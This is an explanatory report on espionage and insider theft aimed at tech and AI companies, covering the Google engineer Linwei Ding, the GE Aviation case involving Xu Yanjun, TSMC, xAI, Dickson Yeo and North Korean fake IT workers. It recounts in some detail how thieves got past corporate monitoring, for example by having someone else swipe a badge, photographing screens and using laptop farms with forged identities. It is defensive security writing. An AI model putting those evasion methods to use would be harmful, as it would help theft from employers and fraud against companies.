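Twitter's secrets were small pieces of data, such as phone numbers, that are useful by themselves and that an employee can read aloud on a call. In this respect, the case is closer to a leak of a lab's plans or research results than to a theft of model weights. Labs also hold users' conversations with chatbots, in which people may reveal far more than an email address. The lesson about access applies almost unchanged to those records.

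Counting look-ups would produce many false alarms at a research lab. A Twitter engineer who opened a single user's account was doing something outside his job, but researchers at a lab read other teams' notes all the time, and the ones who read most may be the most diligent. Restricting what each person can open works better against spies, but it slows research because people get ideas from work they did not strictly need to see.

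Stolen research also takes skill to use. Saudi officials could act on a critic's phone number the same day, but a note on a training method is useful only with engineers who understand it. A foreign intelligence service might therefore value the researcher more than the note. A job in the researcher's home country, like the one Alzabarah wanted in Saudi Arabia, would then benefit both the service and the researcher.

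Labs have the same conflict of interest that Abouammo's job had. They sell to governments and seek investment from them, and the staff who manage those relationships benefit from being liked. A lab can assign two people to each relationship and route requests, including those from former employees, through a shared queue. It can also prevent staff who manage a government client from looking up that government's critics.

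Rules about gifts and contacts still depend on staff being willing to report them. Alzabarah's right to stay in the country depended on his employer. A foreign researcher in the same position who has already done an official a small favour may decide that telling the lab is riskier than doing another.

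## The Google engineer who copied AI chip files, 2022–2026

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than a thousand internal documents about the company's AI chips and data centres while he was looking for work in China and then founding a company there. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding meant to help the Chinese government when he took the files. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

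Unlike Abouammo and Alzabarah at Twitter, who each had a Saudi contact wanting something from them, Ding had to look for people who might want what he had. For most of that time, he was not very good at finding them.

### From job hunt to startup

Ding grew up in China, moved to California at 23 and worked for two chip-design companies before Google hired him in 2019. He wrote software that lets large numbers of GPUs, the chips most companies use to train AI models, work efficiently in Google's data centres. He could also read internal documents about TPUs, the AI chips Google designs for itself.

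In August 2020 the engineer began talking on the messaging service WeChat to a Chinese recruiter, who was an ordinary headhunter as far as anyone has shown. The Wire China, which followed the trial, reports that the recruiter put him in touch with six Chinese companies in 2021 and early 2022. One turned him down because he had too little experience of GPU research. Another worried that Google's engineers might not adapt elsewhere because Google builds so much of its own infrastructure.

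After earlier introductions failed, Ding was introduced to Yuan Ye, chairman of a Beijing startup called Rongshu. They spoke by video in May 2022, and Ding began uploading Google documents to a personal account that month. In June, Yuan offered to make him chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800), plus a bonus and stock. By the end of July, Ding had uploaded nearly 600 documents.

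In August, Yuan asked Ding about Google's internal document library and whether its contents were confidential. Ding replied that the documents were, "but knowledge is not, after one [leaves] the job". That was roughly right for general skills but not for trade secrets. By then, Ding already had a large private collection of the documents.

Ding spent almost five months in China from late October 2022 and met investors on Rongshu's behalf. In April 2023 he and Yuan pitched a plan for AI computing clusters to three large investment firms. None invested, and one asked for more detail about the implementation. Prosecutor Molly Priedeman told the jury that Ding uploaded more Google documents when investors asked for technical detail, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). Ding left Rongshu in late April 2023.

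Ding then set up his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and applied to MiraclePlus, a prestigious Chinese startup incubator. He named a Google vice-president he had never met as a reference. Prosecutors said he controlled the email address used to reply on the vice-president's behalf, and that he downloaded a voice-changing program the day before MiraclePlus was due to phone. It is unclear whether the call happened, but MiraclePlus accepted him and took a 7% stake in his company.

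On 24 November 2023 Ding presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. His slides described him as one of fewer than ten people in the world who could build computing platforms of this size. A document he circulated to colleagues five days later said they only needed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform and then adapt it to China, according to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025). He still worked for Google and had not told it about either company.

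### What the files contained

The government counted 1,255 copied documents, about 14,000 pages, and based its case on 105 that it called trade secrets. They covered the internal design of TPU chips, the machines that house TPUs and GPUs, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one computer, and a networking card that moves data between them. Nothing shown in court concerned model weights. The documents could have helped someone to build a data centre for training AI models, but not to run Google's Gemini.

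Both sides called experts on how much the files would have helped Ding. Prosecutors said theirs had shown that the files would let him "skip huge parts of the design process" for a supercomputer that had taken Google over ten years to develop. The defence expert, Steve Novak, found it very implausible that anyone could rebuild the system, or even parts of it, from the 105 documents.

Ding had most of the files when he pitched to the three investment firms and still could not persuade them, which supports Novak's view. But he was a mid-level engineer with a tiny staff. A large chip company with hundreds of specialists might have learned much more from the same files, even if that was only which designs Google had chosen.

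### Nineteen months of warnings

Google had plenty of evidence before it acted.

| Date | What happened | Google's response |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 to April 2023 | Ding uploaded over 1,200 documents from his work laptop to a personal account | Logged the uploads, but found them only in late December 2023 |
| October 2022 to March 2023 | He spent almost five months in China | Not public |
| Summer 2023 | He downloaded a voice changer to his work laptop | None known |
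| November 2023 | He pitched Zhisuan in public, and MiraclePlus published a profile of him | Heard about it from an outsider five weeks later |
| 2 December 2023 | He uploaded more files, to a second personal account | Interviewed him and closed the case |
| 4, 6 and 8 December 2023 | Someone used his badge at his California office while he was in China | Found out from camera footage in late December |

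Part of the explanation is the volume of monitoring data. At the trial, Google's security staff said that the software tracking uploads and downloads on company devices records six million events a day. Another system collects about three trillion data points a day on what employees do. Ding's copies also lacked details, such as the author and the original folder, that the software relied on to recognise sensitive material. He had kept copious notes about his work since his first day, so copying things down was normal for him. His lawyers argued that he had only been taking notes.

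Ding gave his intern his badge and asked her to swipe it occasionally so that he would seem to be at work. She testified that he hadn't told her he was raising money for a startup, and that employees often swiped for each other after Google began requiring them to return to the office. The indictment describes an automatic alert for when someone's badge is used in one place and their login comes from another. The alert evidently failed, and The Wire China reports that Google missed the mismatch even though his laptop's IP address should have shown he was in China.

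The worst failure came on 8 December, when an investigator, Bradley Fuller, questioned Ding by video. Google's software had flagged Ding's 2 December upload of 66 files, some of which contained information about employees, and Fuller suspected that Ding might be leaving and planning to poach colleagues. He called at 9 a.m. Pacific time, which was 1 a.m. in China. Fuller later testified that the room was very dark, that Ding looked dishevelled and that he didn't seem to be in the office. Ding told him that he had no other job and wasn't looking for one, and signed a statement that he had searched his devices and accounts and deleted everything confidential. Fuller closed the case.

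If Fuller had gone back through the upload logs, he would have found the files uploaded in 2022 and 2023. Google found them quickly when it looked three weeks later. A flagged upload is a good reason to check everything the same person has uploaded before, which takes far less work than judging six million events a day.

The interview also warned Ding, much as Twitter's had warned Alzabarah. Six days later he booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January. Less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December, he also downloaded the stolen files to his own computer, although he had already signed the statement that he no longer had any.

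### The tip

Late on 28 December, someone outside Google, who has not been publicly identified, told the company about the Beijing presentation. Google suspended Ding's network access about an hour later. But he got into the office the next morning with a guest badge and deleted thousands of files from his laptop before security staff locked it remotely. The deletions achieved little because Google had the logs and the copies were still in his personal account, where the FBI found them.

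Google collected the laptop on 4 January and went to the FBI on the 5th, two days before the flight. Agents got a warrant and broke down Ding's door at six the next morning. They seized his passport and questioned him without reading him his rights, so the judge kept the interview out of the trial.

At the trial, prosecutors had a reason to make Google's security look good, because a trade-secret charge can fail if the company protected its secrets carelessly. Their indictment describes guards, cameras, logging and limits on who could read sensitive files. The defence answered that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents, that some documents carried no confidentiality notice, and that Google's labelling system made no sense, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

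The jury sided with the prosecutors after about three hours. The verdict means Google's precautions were legally reasonable, even though one engineer was able to collect documents for almost a year.

### Why the espionage convictions fell

The espionage counts were the more difficult part of the case. Ding first argued that they should not go to trial because no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Courthouse News reported that Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the argument because the statute does not require such sponsorship or coordination. Prosecutors only had to prove Ding's intent or knowledge.

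There was evidence that the engineer wanted state bodies as partners. He cited Chinese government AI policy in his pitches, and an internal Zhisuan memo described plans to sell to state agencies and universities. He applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai and promised to help China reach an international level in computing power. According to the Department of Justice's release *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he also meant to help two state-controlled entities build an AI supercomputer and develop chips. In the same release, an FBI official called the verdict, which stood for less than seven months, the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage.

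The defence said that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents. His lawyer Lora Krsulich told the jury it would hear no evidence that technology had gone to the Communist Party. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent the files to anyone. They told the jury that it was no crime to start a business in China or to want China to succeed, but that Ding had offered to help a foreign government build the technology he had stolen.

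The dispute after the trial was about timing. Ding uploaded the trade secrets between May 2022 and April 2023, but the evidence about government partners dated from September to December 2023. Prosecutors argued that a jury could infer he had planned from the beginning to work with state bodies. Chhabria called this "too great a leap" at a hearing in May, according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*. Prosecutors also argued that Ding committed the crime again in December 2023, when he downloaded the files to his own computer and was already courting state bodies. Chhabria doubted that Ding could steal files he had already stolen. He also said that prosecutors had never presented the download to the jury as a theft, as Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*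 reports.

In June the judge upheld the theft convictions, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial*, 2026). On 20 August he acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. He found that none of Ding's Chinese colleagues appeared to be affiliated with the government, and that the late-2023 evidence suggested only "an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). He called it a rare trial in which the government had won a conviction without enough evidence on one element of the crime (Miller, *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction*, 2026).

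The reasoning seems right on this evidence, but it leaves a gap in the law. Someone who copies files for a foreign ministry intends to benefit a government from the start, but someone who looks for customers only after copying may have had no particular government in mind, even if a state company ends up with everything. The more serious charge therefore fits recruited spies much better than people like Ding, though the lab could lose just as much either way.

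### A year less a day

Besides the prison term, Ding received two years of supervised release and must pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026). Miller also reports a $2,500 fine, but *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) gives the amount as $25,000.

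The acquittal removed the counts with the highest maximum sentence, but that can't fully explain the outcome. Federal sentencing guidelines for theft depend heavily on how much the victim lost or the thief meant to take. Ding's lawyers argued that Google had lost nothing and that prosecutors could not show he had intended to cause a financial loss. They put the proper range at zero to six months and asked for three months of home confinement. They could also quote the judge's earlier finding that Ding had never used the documents to build a product and seemed incapable of getting his startup off the ground, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes a description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Chhabria imposed a harsher sentence than the defence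 requested, but he had evidently accepted much of its account of Ding.

The missing day may have been deliberate. Under US immigration law, a theft conviction with a sentence of a year or more can count as an aggravated felony, which makes it very hard for a permanent resident to avoid deportation.

Other engineers have fared worse. The Department of Justice reported that Chenguang Gong pleaded guilty to one count after transferring more than 3,600 files from a California research company, and was sentenced to 46 months in prison. The files described sensors for detecting missile launches and protecting fighter aircraft, so the harm was easier to see. Anthony Levandowski, who left Google in 2016 and founded a self-driving truck company, is a closer comparison. Prosecutors recommended 27 months in the *United States’ Sentencing Memo* (2020). The judge sentenced him to 18 months, and President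 Trump pardoned him in January 2021.

On 19 October 2026 the American government imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three MiraclePlus investment vehicles, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). Americans may no longer invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or debt. Prosecutors at Ding's trial had accused him of deceiving MiraclePlus with the fake reference, but the sanctions law also covers those who benefit from a theft, and it doesn't require a conviction for economic espionage.

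### Chipmaking secrets at TSMC

In August 2025 TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, said its routine monitoring had found unauthorised activity that pointed to a possible leak. The same month, Taiwanese prosecutors charged three people over secrets from its 2-nanometre process, then its newest chipmaking technology.

The central defendant, Chen Li-ming, had left TSMC to work for the Taiwanese arm of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that sells chipmaking equipment. Prosecutors accused him of asking former colleagues for confidential documents and photographing them so that Tokyo Electron could improve its machines and win more orders from TSMC. They sought prison sentences of 14 years for Chen and nine and seven years for two engineers who were still at TSMC at the time. Tokyo Electron dismissed Chen. In December 2025, prosecutors also charged its Taiwanese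 subsidiary with failing to prevent the theft.

If the charges are accurate, checks on Chen's last weeks at TSMC would not have caught him, because he had already left when he asked friends still working there for documents they had access to. Photographing a screen also leaves no upload to detect, so a company has to notice who is opening which documents.

### xAI's claim against a departing engineer

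In its suit against Xuechen Li, Elon Musk's AI company xAI alleged that the beneficiary was another American AI lab, OpenAI. Li was an early engineer at xAI and worked on its Grok models. xAI alleged in August 2025 that he had copied confidential files to his own storage around the time he accepted a job at OpenAI and sold about $7 million of xAI stock. It said he had admitted taking files when it confronted him.

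In September 2025 Judge Rita Lin issued a temporary emergency order barring Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI or another competitor until xAI could confirm that he had deleted its material. The order was meant to preserve the situation during the case and did not establish that he stole anything.

xAI also sued OpenAI and accused it of hiring away staff to get at secrets. Lin dismissed that complaint in February 2026, with permission to amend it, because it did not describe misconduct by OpenAI itself. A lab can want an engineer without wanting the engineer's files. Hiring labs could protect themselves by telling recruits in writing to bring nothing, and by asking no interview questions that only a confidential document could answer.

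### Catching someone who has no handler

Ding did for himself what an intelligence officer does when recruiting a source. He knew what he could access, he was dissatisfied with his job, and a headhunter and an incubator gave him ordinary ways to meet people with money. The Shanghai talent programme took applications, so he could contact a government body without being approached first. Training staff to report strange approaches would not have helped, as it would not have with Theodore Hall at Los Alamos.

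A self-directed thief has to advertise, a weakness that a recruited spy lacks. Ding needed investors to believe that he understood Google's systems, so he said so on stage, and MiraclePlus published his biography the next day. Searching public company records and startup events, in Chinese as well as English, for the names of staff with access to the most sensitive files might have exposed him a month sooner. Labs should limit such searches to business activity that conflicts with the job and apply them to everyone with the same access, because searching only for employees with Chinese names would be unfair and would have missed Levandowski.

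Requiring employees to declare outside work is easy, but it mainly reveals the outside work of honest people. Google's contract already banned competing work, and Ding ignored it. A yearly declaration would still help a little, because some people who would keep quiet about outside work are reluctant to sign a lie. The company could also dismiss someone for a false declaration without having to argue about what counts as a trade secret.

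Exit checks, which review what a departing employee has copied, miss anything copied before the period they cover. Ding stopped uploading his main collection eight months before he resigned. A review of his last 90 days would have found the 66 files from December but none of the 105 trade secrets. For staff with access to a lab's most valuable methods, the review should cover their whole employment, which is possible if the lab keeps the logs. The lab should also cut their access to sensitive material on the day they resign. Two days after resigning, Ding was still trying to open internal documents, including some he had no permission to see.

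File-access alerts can detect theft before an employee resigns. An alert for bulk uploads to personal accounts would probably have caught Ding in May 2022, when he moved 129 documents in a day. Blocking such uploads from work laptops would be simpler, but it would irritate staff who use the same cloud service at home and at work, and a determined thief could photograph the screen instead. TSMC's case suggests alerts on opening documents can catch some of that photography too. Alerts also produce false alarms, so a lab needs investigators with enough time to look into each alert properly.

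## A lecture invitation to a jet-engine engineer, 2017–2018

Linwei Ding had to look for people who wanted Google's files, but David Zheng, an engineer at the American jet-engine maker GE Aviation, was approached with a flattering message on LinkedIn. A Chinese university invited him to give a talk in 2017, paid for by Xu Yanjun, an MSS officer who wanted GE's fan-blade designs. The FBI persuaded Zheng to cooperate and used him to draw Xu to Brussels, where Belgian police arrested Xu on 1 April 2018. A jury convicted Xu in 2021, and prosecutors never charged Zheng.

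### The talk in Nanjing

GE makes the large fan blades of some engines from composite materials, which are lighter than metals such as titanium. At the time of the trial, no other company had managed to copy them. The invitation came from Chen Feng, who said he headed the international exchange office at Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics. He offered to cover Zheng's travel and suggested a talk on composites in aircraft engines, according to *United States v. Yanjun Xu* (Davis, 2024), the appeals court opinion that upheld Xu's conviction.

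Zheng warned Chen that he could not share GE's proprietary information. But according to *I know spying when I see it and this is spying*, a report by the Cincinnati television station WCPO, he testified that he kept the invitation from GE because the company had strict rules against presenting at universities abroad. His co-workers thought he was going to a family wedding.

Before leaving, Zheng copied five export-controlled GE training documents to his personal laptop to help him prepare. On 2 June 2017 he had lunch with Chen and Xu, who was posing as "Qu Hui" from a provincial science association. When the projector wouldn't show his slides, Zheng let someone from the university plug a USB drive into the laptop. It is unclear whether anyone copied the GE documents from it. GE later described the impact as "minimal", according to WCPO's *How the Cincinnati FBI cracked the Chinese spy case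 at GE Aviation*.

Zheng received $3,500 for the talk and his expenses. He seems to have had second thoughts. According to an affidavit by FBI agent Bradley Hull, he asked the university to delete the presentation it already had and sent a version with some of the content removed.

GE's rule may have made this worse, because Zheng could expect a refusal and so had a reason not to ask permission. GE then lost the chance to ask who was paying. A lab that wants staff to report invitations probably has to approve most of them, and quickly.

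### How the FBI and GE found out

During the trial, WCPO's *People in intelligence like us* reported that GE had noticed suspicious activity and alerted the FBI. But WCPO's *GE Aviation leaders testify against accused Chinese spy* (2021) reported that Eric Ridder, GE's vice-president for cyber security, later testified that the FBI had alerted GE. His account is more convincing, since a company has little reason to play down its vigilance. The FBI has not explained how it learned of the trip. Prosecutors thanked GE for its "internal controls" when they announced the charges, but there is no good evidence that those controls caught Zheng.

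GE handled the questioning of Zheng better than Twitter and Google, which had questioned their employees before agents were ready to act. GE asked him to come in, supposedly to collect his laptop, but never gave it back. Its security staff then questioned him while FBI agents secretly watched and listened. On 1 November 2017 agents searched his home, car and phone.

Hull told Ingber (2026), in *Tricked and Extradited*, an International Spy Museum podcast, that the FBI interviewed Zheng for nearly eight hours before he admitted that some of his actions were illegal. The agents then offered him a deal in which prosecutors would not charge him if he helped the FBI go after the people who had targeted him.

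### From general topics to a laptop

From then on, the FBI planned Zheng's side of the conversation. Hull's team gave him a branching script in English and Mandarin. Agents read the messages every few hours and told him which branch to follow.

To get past Chen, the agents had Zheng offer to lecture again at Chinese New Year, when Hull knew the university would be empty, and Chen passed him to Xu. In December the FBI got a warrant for Xu's iCloud account, where he had backed up a diary of his meetings with sources. The diary showed that Xu loathed his supervisor, so the agents invented a difficult boss for Zheng to complain about.

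The requests then grew quickly, as the Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2018) sets out.

| Date | What Chen or Xu asked for | What Zheng gave them |
|---|---|---|
| 10 May 2017 | A talk on the latest uses of composites in aircraft engines | The talk, on 2 June |
| 23 January 2018 | "System specification, design process" | Part of a GE presentation, marked as proprietary, on 3 February |
| 4 February | His view of a list of questions about fan blades and their casings | A warning that some touched on GE's commercial secrets |
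| 5 February | A sorted list of the files on his work computer | An edited list, on 14 February |
| 28 February | The work computer, brought to Europe | A promise to bring it |
| 10 March | More data: "Anything design related would work" | Nothing |

GE's experts approved everything before it was sent. The two-page document sent on 3 February was real and described how an engine's casing keeps a broken blade from escaping. The file list was only partly real, because GE had removed everything sensitive from it. Xu told Zheng that "they" had looked at the list and that it was "pretty good stuff". He also reassured Zheng that there was no need to do everything at once, because "this won't be the last time, right?"

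Xu's lawyers said he was the victim of an FBI setup and that cultural differences explained his aliases. They called no witnesses. The setup argument has some merit, because every request for confidential material in the table came after the FBI had taken over. Nobody knows whether Zheng would have gone that far on his own. But the FBI wrote only Zheng's side of the conversation, and Xu chose to ask for the file list and explained how to make one. When Zheng warned him about commercial secrets, Xu replied that they could discuss it in person.

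### The arrest in Brussels

Xu first told Zheng to hand over the laptop in Amsterdam. The MSS would keep it for a week and return it in Paris so that Zheng could take it home. The FBI preferred Belgium, which had agreed to help and had an economic espionage law much like the American one. That similarity would make it easier to persuade a Belgian judge to extradite Xu.

Zheng told Xu that he had no time to reach Amsterdam because his boss had ruined the team's Easter weekend and was making up for it with a brunch. Xu swore at him and said he had permission to visit the Netherlands and France, but not Brussels. He came to Brussels anyway. FBI staff from the embassy posed as the GE team at a real brunch, in case the MSS was watching.

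Surveillance officers lost Xu in the Easter crowds, but he came back to the café where he was to meet Zheng and photographed it. Four plainclothes officers picked up Xu and a colleague and carried them about 300 yards to the police cars.

Police found blank memory cards, an empty hard drive and envelopes holding $7,000 and more than €7,700, according to WCPO's *FBI testifies to cryptic text messages, envelopes of cash* (2021). Someone remotely wiped the colleague's phone the next day. Another phone held family photographs of Zheng, who still had relatives in China, and a note about fan blades. In testimony, agent Hull interpreted the photographs as a possible means of coercion, but there is no evidence that anyone threatened Zheng.

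### Twenty years, then an exchange

On 5 November 2021 the jury convicted Xu on all four counts of conspiring and attempting to commit economic espionage and trade-secret theft. Ding's judge doubted that Ding meant to help a government, but that intent was much easier to prove for Xu, who worked for one. The law also punishes attempts, so Xu could be convicted without GE losing anything valuable.

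To work out the sentencing range, the judge had to estimate the loss Xu had intended. Hull told Ingber that GE put the cost of losing the laptop's contents at $1.42 billion. The judge estimated about $50 million, assuming that a Chinese competitor would take 1% of GE's commercial engine business for one year. He sentenced Xu to 20 years in November 2022, and the appeals court upheld both the method and the sentence in 2024.

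Xu had served about six and a half years of that when President Biden granted him clemency on 22 November 2024 in exchange for the Americans Mark Swidan, Kai Li and John Leung, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House acknowledges three Chinese nationals granted clemency in hostage exchange deal*. Fortune (2024) reported that China said at least three of the people returned to it had been held for "political purposes". The exchange did not overturn Xu's conviction.

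Hull has said the 20-year sentence was meant to send the MSS a message. The arrest may have been a stronger message, because an officer who cannot safely travel to Europe has to bring sources to China or work online.

### Hackers and a student in Chicago

Xu's other operations show why watching only the engineers who know the secrets would be a mistake. Xu recruited people who worked at a facility in China owned by Safran, a French aerospace company that makes engines. In 2013 he told one of them to plant malware on the laptop of a French colleague who often visited. The aim was to use the laptop to get into Safran's network in France, according to the Department of Justice's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison*. The French employee testified that his laptop was infected during a visit in January 2014.

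The insider did not need to understand engines or have access to the designs. A few minutes with a colleague's computer could be enough, and hackers could do the rest remotely. An AI lab with an office abroad therefore has to consider everyone who can reach a visitor's laptop, including support staff and contractors. Xu's unit also used lecture visits to get into computers. While MSS officers took guests to dinner, others hacked or copied the computers in the guests' hotel rooms. A visitor who refused every improper question could still have everything on the laptop stolen. The simplest defence is to travel with a laptop that holds only the slides.

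Ji Chaoqun, a Chinese student in Chicago, helped Xu choose people to approach. Xu registered him as an overseas agent in January 2014 and sent him the names of at least nine people in America whom the MSS might recruit. Ji supplied detailed background reports on them. In 2016 he joined the US Army through a programme for foreigners with useful skills, such as speaking Chinese, and planned to get citizenship and then a top-secret clearance. A jury convicted him in September 2022 of working for the MSS. Biden freed him in the same exchange as Xu.

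Background research of this kind is much easier to do on AI labs' staff. Many researchers list their employer, co-authors, university and current interests on a personal website, so an intelligence service may be able to collect these details without the help of a student in Chicago.

Arthur Gau, an engineer at the American company Honeywell, went further than Zheng. He testified that Xu gave him $5,000 in cash and a plane ticket for a university talk in 2017. Before the visit, he emailed slides that included proprietary material. The FBI found him through a recording on Xu's phone, and he pleaded guilty to exporting items without a licence.

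### Dickson Yeo's consultancy

Dickson Yeo, a Singaporean doctoral student, was a target himself before he became a recruiter. In 2015 he gave a talk in Beijing on politics in Southeast Asia. People who said they worked for Chinese think tanks then offered him money for political reports, and he came to understand that several of them were intelligence officers. He kept working for them, according to the statement of facts that accompanied his guilty plea in an American court in July 2020.

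In 2018 Yeo set up a fake consultancy with the same name as a well-known American firm and advertised jobs. More than 400 people sent CVs, about 90% of them American military or government personnel with security clearances. Yeo passed the interesting CVs to a Chinese intelligence officer. Job applicants describe themselves as fully as they can, so Yeo got the information he needed without the malicious software that some fake recruiters send.

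Yeo found other targets on LinkedIn and commissioned reports from them, supposedly for clients in Asia. A civilian who worked on the F-35 fighter for the US Air Force wrote about Japan's decision to buy the aircraft. An army officer at the Pentagon wrote about how an American withdrawal from Afghanistan would affect China, and received at least $2,000. Yeo looked for people who were short of money or unhappy at work. In November 2019 he flew back to the United States to ask the officer for classified information, and the FBI arrested him on arrival. A judge sentenced him to 14 months in prison.

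The reports gave Yeo's handlers some information, but they also served as a test of the people who wrote them. Someone who delivers a good report on time, for cash, without asking who the client is, may do the same with a harder question. Background checks focused on China might have missed Yeo because he was Singaporean and his consultancy looked American.

### Why this looks like normal work to an AI researcher

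Zheng's employer at least had a clear rule against foreign lectures. Many AI researchers come from universities, where an invited talk is an honour and the host normally pays for the flight and often adds a fee. They may visit their old department whenever they go home. Investors pay specialists by the hour to explain a technology, and think tanks commission papers from people who work on AI policy. Almost all of these offers are honest, and American prosecutors have sometimes misjudged such contacts in cases against academics with ties to China.

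The line between public and secret is also harder to see at an AI lab than at GE. GE put warning labels on documents, and export rules covered some of its technology. After a talk on a published paper, someone may ask an AI researcher whether the method still works on a much larger model. Answering "we tried that, and it didn't" sounds like ordinary scientific candour, but it gives away a secret.

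A spy seeking training methods might not need the risky later steps, because a researcher who remembers the important settings can explain them over dinner in Nanjing. In contrast, Xu wanted the laptop because Zheng could not memorize GE's design data, and Xu had to leave China to get it.

The appeals court listed much of the evidence that Xu was after secrets. Zheng could see some of it at the time, including the signs below.

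| Sign | What happened | What an honest host would do |
|---|---|---|
| The payer is not the host | The university invited Zheng, but the money came from a science association | Explain who is paying and why |
| The questions follow the employer's secrets | Xu's list concerned blades that only GE made | Ask about the speaker's published work |
| An objection does not end the matter | Xu offered to discuss GE's secrets in person | Apologise and drop the question |
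| The contact wants to avoid the employer | Xu discouraged sending material from GE's email and wanted to meet where colleagues wouldn't see them | Happily copy in the employer |
| The contact wants files more than expertise | Xu asked for a file list and then the computer | Have no use for either |

The useful signs came late. When Zheng accepted the invitation, he could have noticed only that a stranger wanted to hear about his specialty, which is normal for an invited speaker. The last two signs are almost conclusive, but by the time they appeared he had already broken GE's rules and taken the money. At no point could he see the false name or the MSS job.

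A lab could make the fourth sign appear earlier by having staff copy in their employer when they reply to any paid invitation. An honest host would hardly notice. A spy could go along with this and behave perfectly on the first visit, but the lab would still know about the contact before any money changed hands. For paid reports, staff should also ask for the client's name. Yeo's writers thought they were working for clients in Asia, and staff would have to take a lot on trust from a consultant who can't name the client.

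### Should a lab let the FBI run its employee?

Hull told Ingber that many companies, when the FBI warns them about an employee, fire the person and consider the matter closed. Firing protects the company's files from that employee but leaves the intelligence officer free to approach another. GE's cooperation put an MSS officer in prison and gave the FBI his phones, which led the bureau to Gau.

GE took limited risks because it had suspended Zheng without pay and kept his laptop, so he could not betray it again. A lab should insist on the same precautions and keep the right to approve every document used as bait. Finding safe bait would be harder than it was for GE. Two pages about an engine casing were unlikely to let anyone build the engine, but two pages from an AI lab might contain the whole method, and even a list of file names could show which experiments were under way.

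GE fired Zheng from his $130,000-a-year job, and he delivered food for Uber while he was helping the FBI. His agreement with prosecutors bans him from working in aviation. He had broken GE's rules and taken export-controlled documents to China, so some penalty was fair. But his treatment could deter others from coming forward. Labs could promise that anyone who reports a contact before handing over confidential material will keep their job. They can't promise immunity from prosecution, but they can offer to pay for a lawyer the employee can consult before talking to the FBI.

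## North Korean job applicants and fake recruiters

North Korean IT workers apply for remote jobs under false names, while North Korean hackers pose as recruiters to get malware onto the computers of people who already have jobs. The IT workers mostly want wages, though some have stolen cryptocurrency or military data. The fake recruiters have stolen far more money and also target defence secrets.

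### How a false hire works

The applicant first needs an American identity. One group used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 companies between 2021 and October 2024, according to a Justice Department indictment (2025). Its members looked up more than 700 people through a background-check service and forged driving licences that combined a real person's name with the worker's photograph. Background checks on the name came back clean because the person existed and had done nothing wrong, and the photograph on the licence matched the face on a video call.

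Some workers get their identities from a broker. One broker, Oleksandr Didenko, managed up to 871 of them, according to CyberScoop.

Once hired, the worker asks the company to mail a laptop to an American address. A paid helper there sets it up for remote control, so that someone in China or North Korea can use it while appearing to work from an American home. A house with many such laptops is called a laptop farm.

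Christina Chapman ran a laptop farm in Arizona. She labelled each laptop with the company that owned it and the stolen identity tied to it, according to Fortune (2025). Investigators seized about 90 laptops from her home in October 2023. Court documents allege that she shipped 49 company computers abroad, some to a Chinese city on the North Korean border, SecurityWeek reports. She told the FBI she had no idea North Korea was involved, but she pleaded guilty in February 2025 and was sentenced to 102 months in prison, according to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025).

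The scheme Chapman assisted collected about $17.1 million from 309 companies, an average of roughly $55,000 each. That is well under a year's pay for most American software engineers, so many of these jobs probably lasted only a few months.

Prosecutors can rarely reach the workers, so they concentrate on the helpers. In June 2025 the Justice Department announced searches of 29 known or suspected laptop farms in 16 states and the seizure of about 200 computers. Two New Jersey men named in the indictment, Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, later pleaded guilty and were sentenced to 108 and 92 months, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. The other eight defendants are still at large. All these sentences are far longer than the one Linwei Ding received for taking Google's chip files, probably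 because lost wages are easier to measure than the value of a design document.

The arrests have not ended the scheme. In October 2026 the US government charged another 14 people with helping the workers and seized 187 devices (Reddy, 2026, *US announces sweeping crackdown on North Koreans working for American IT firms*). Two weeks later it sanctioned eight North Koreans and two Russians (Sokolin, 2026, *US sanctions 10 North Korean and Russian nationals*).

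### Three hires at one defence firm

The case closest to an AI lab involves a California company that makes AI-powered equipment for the military. The company, which prosecutors call Company C, hired three of the group's fake applicants within seven weeks in early 2024.

| | Home state the applicant gave | Where the laptop went | Hired | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hire | California | New Jersey | 9 January | $33,757 |
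| Second hire | Georgia | New York | 25 January | $26,278 |
| Third hire | Georgia, with a California licence | California | 21 February | $17,038 |

The first two applied on the same day. It is unclear whether three people did the work or one person did it under three names.

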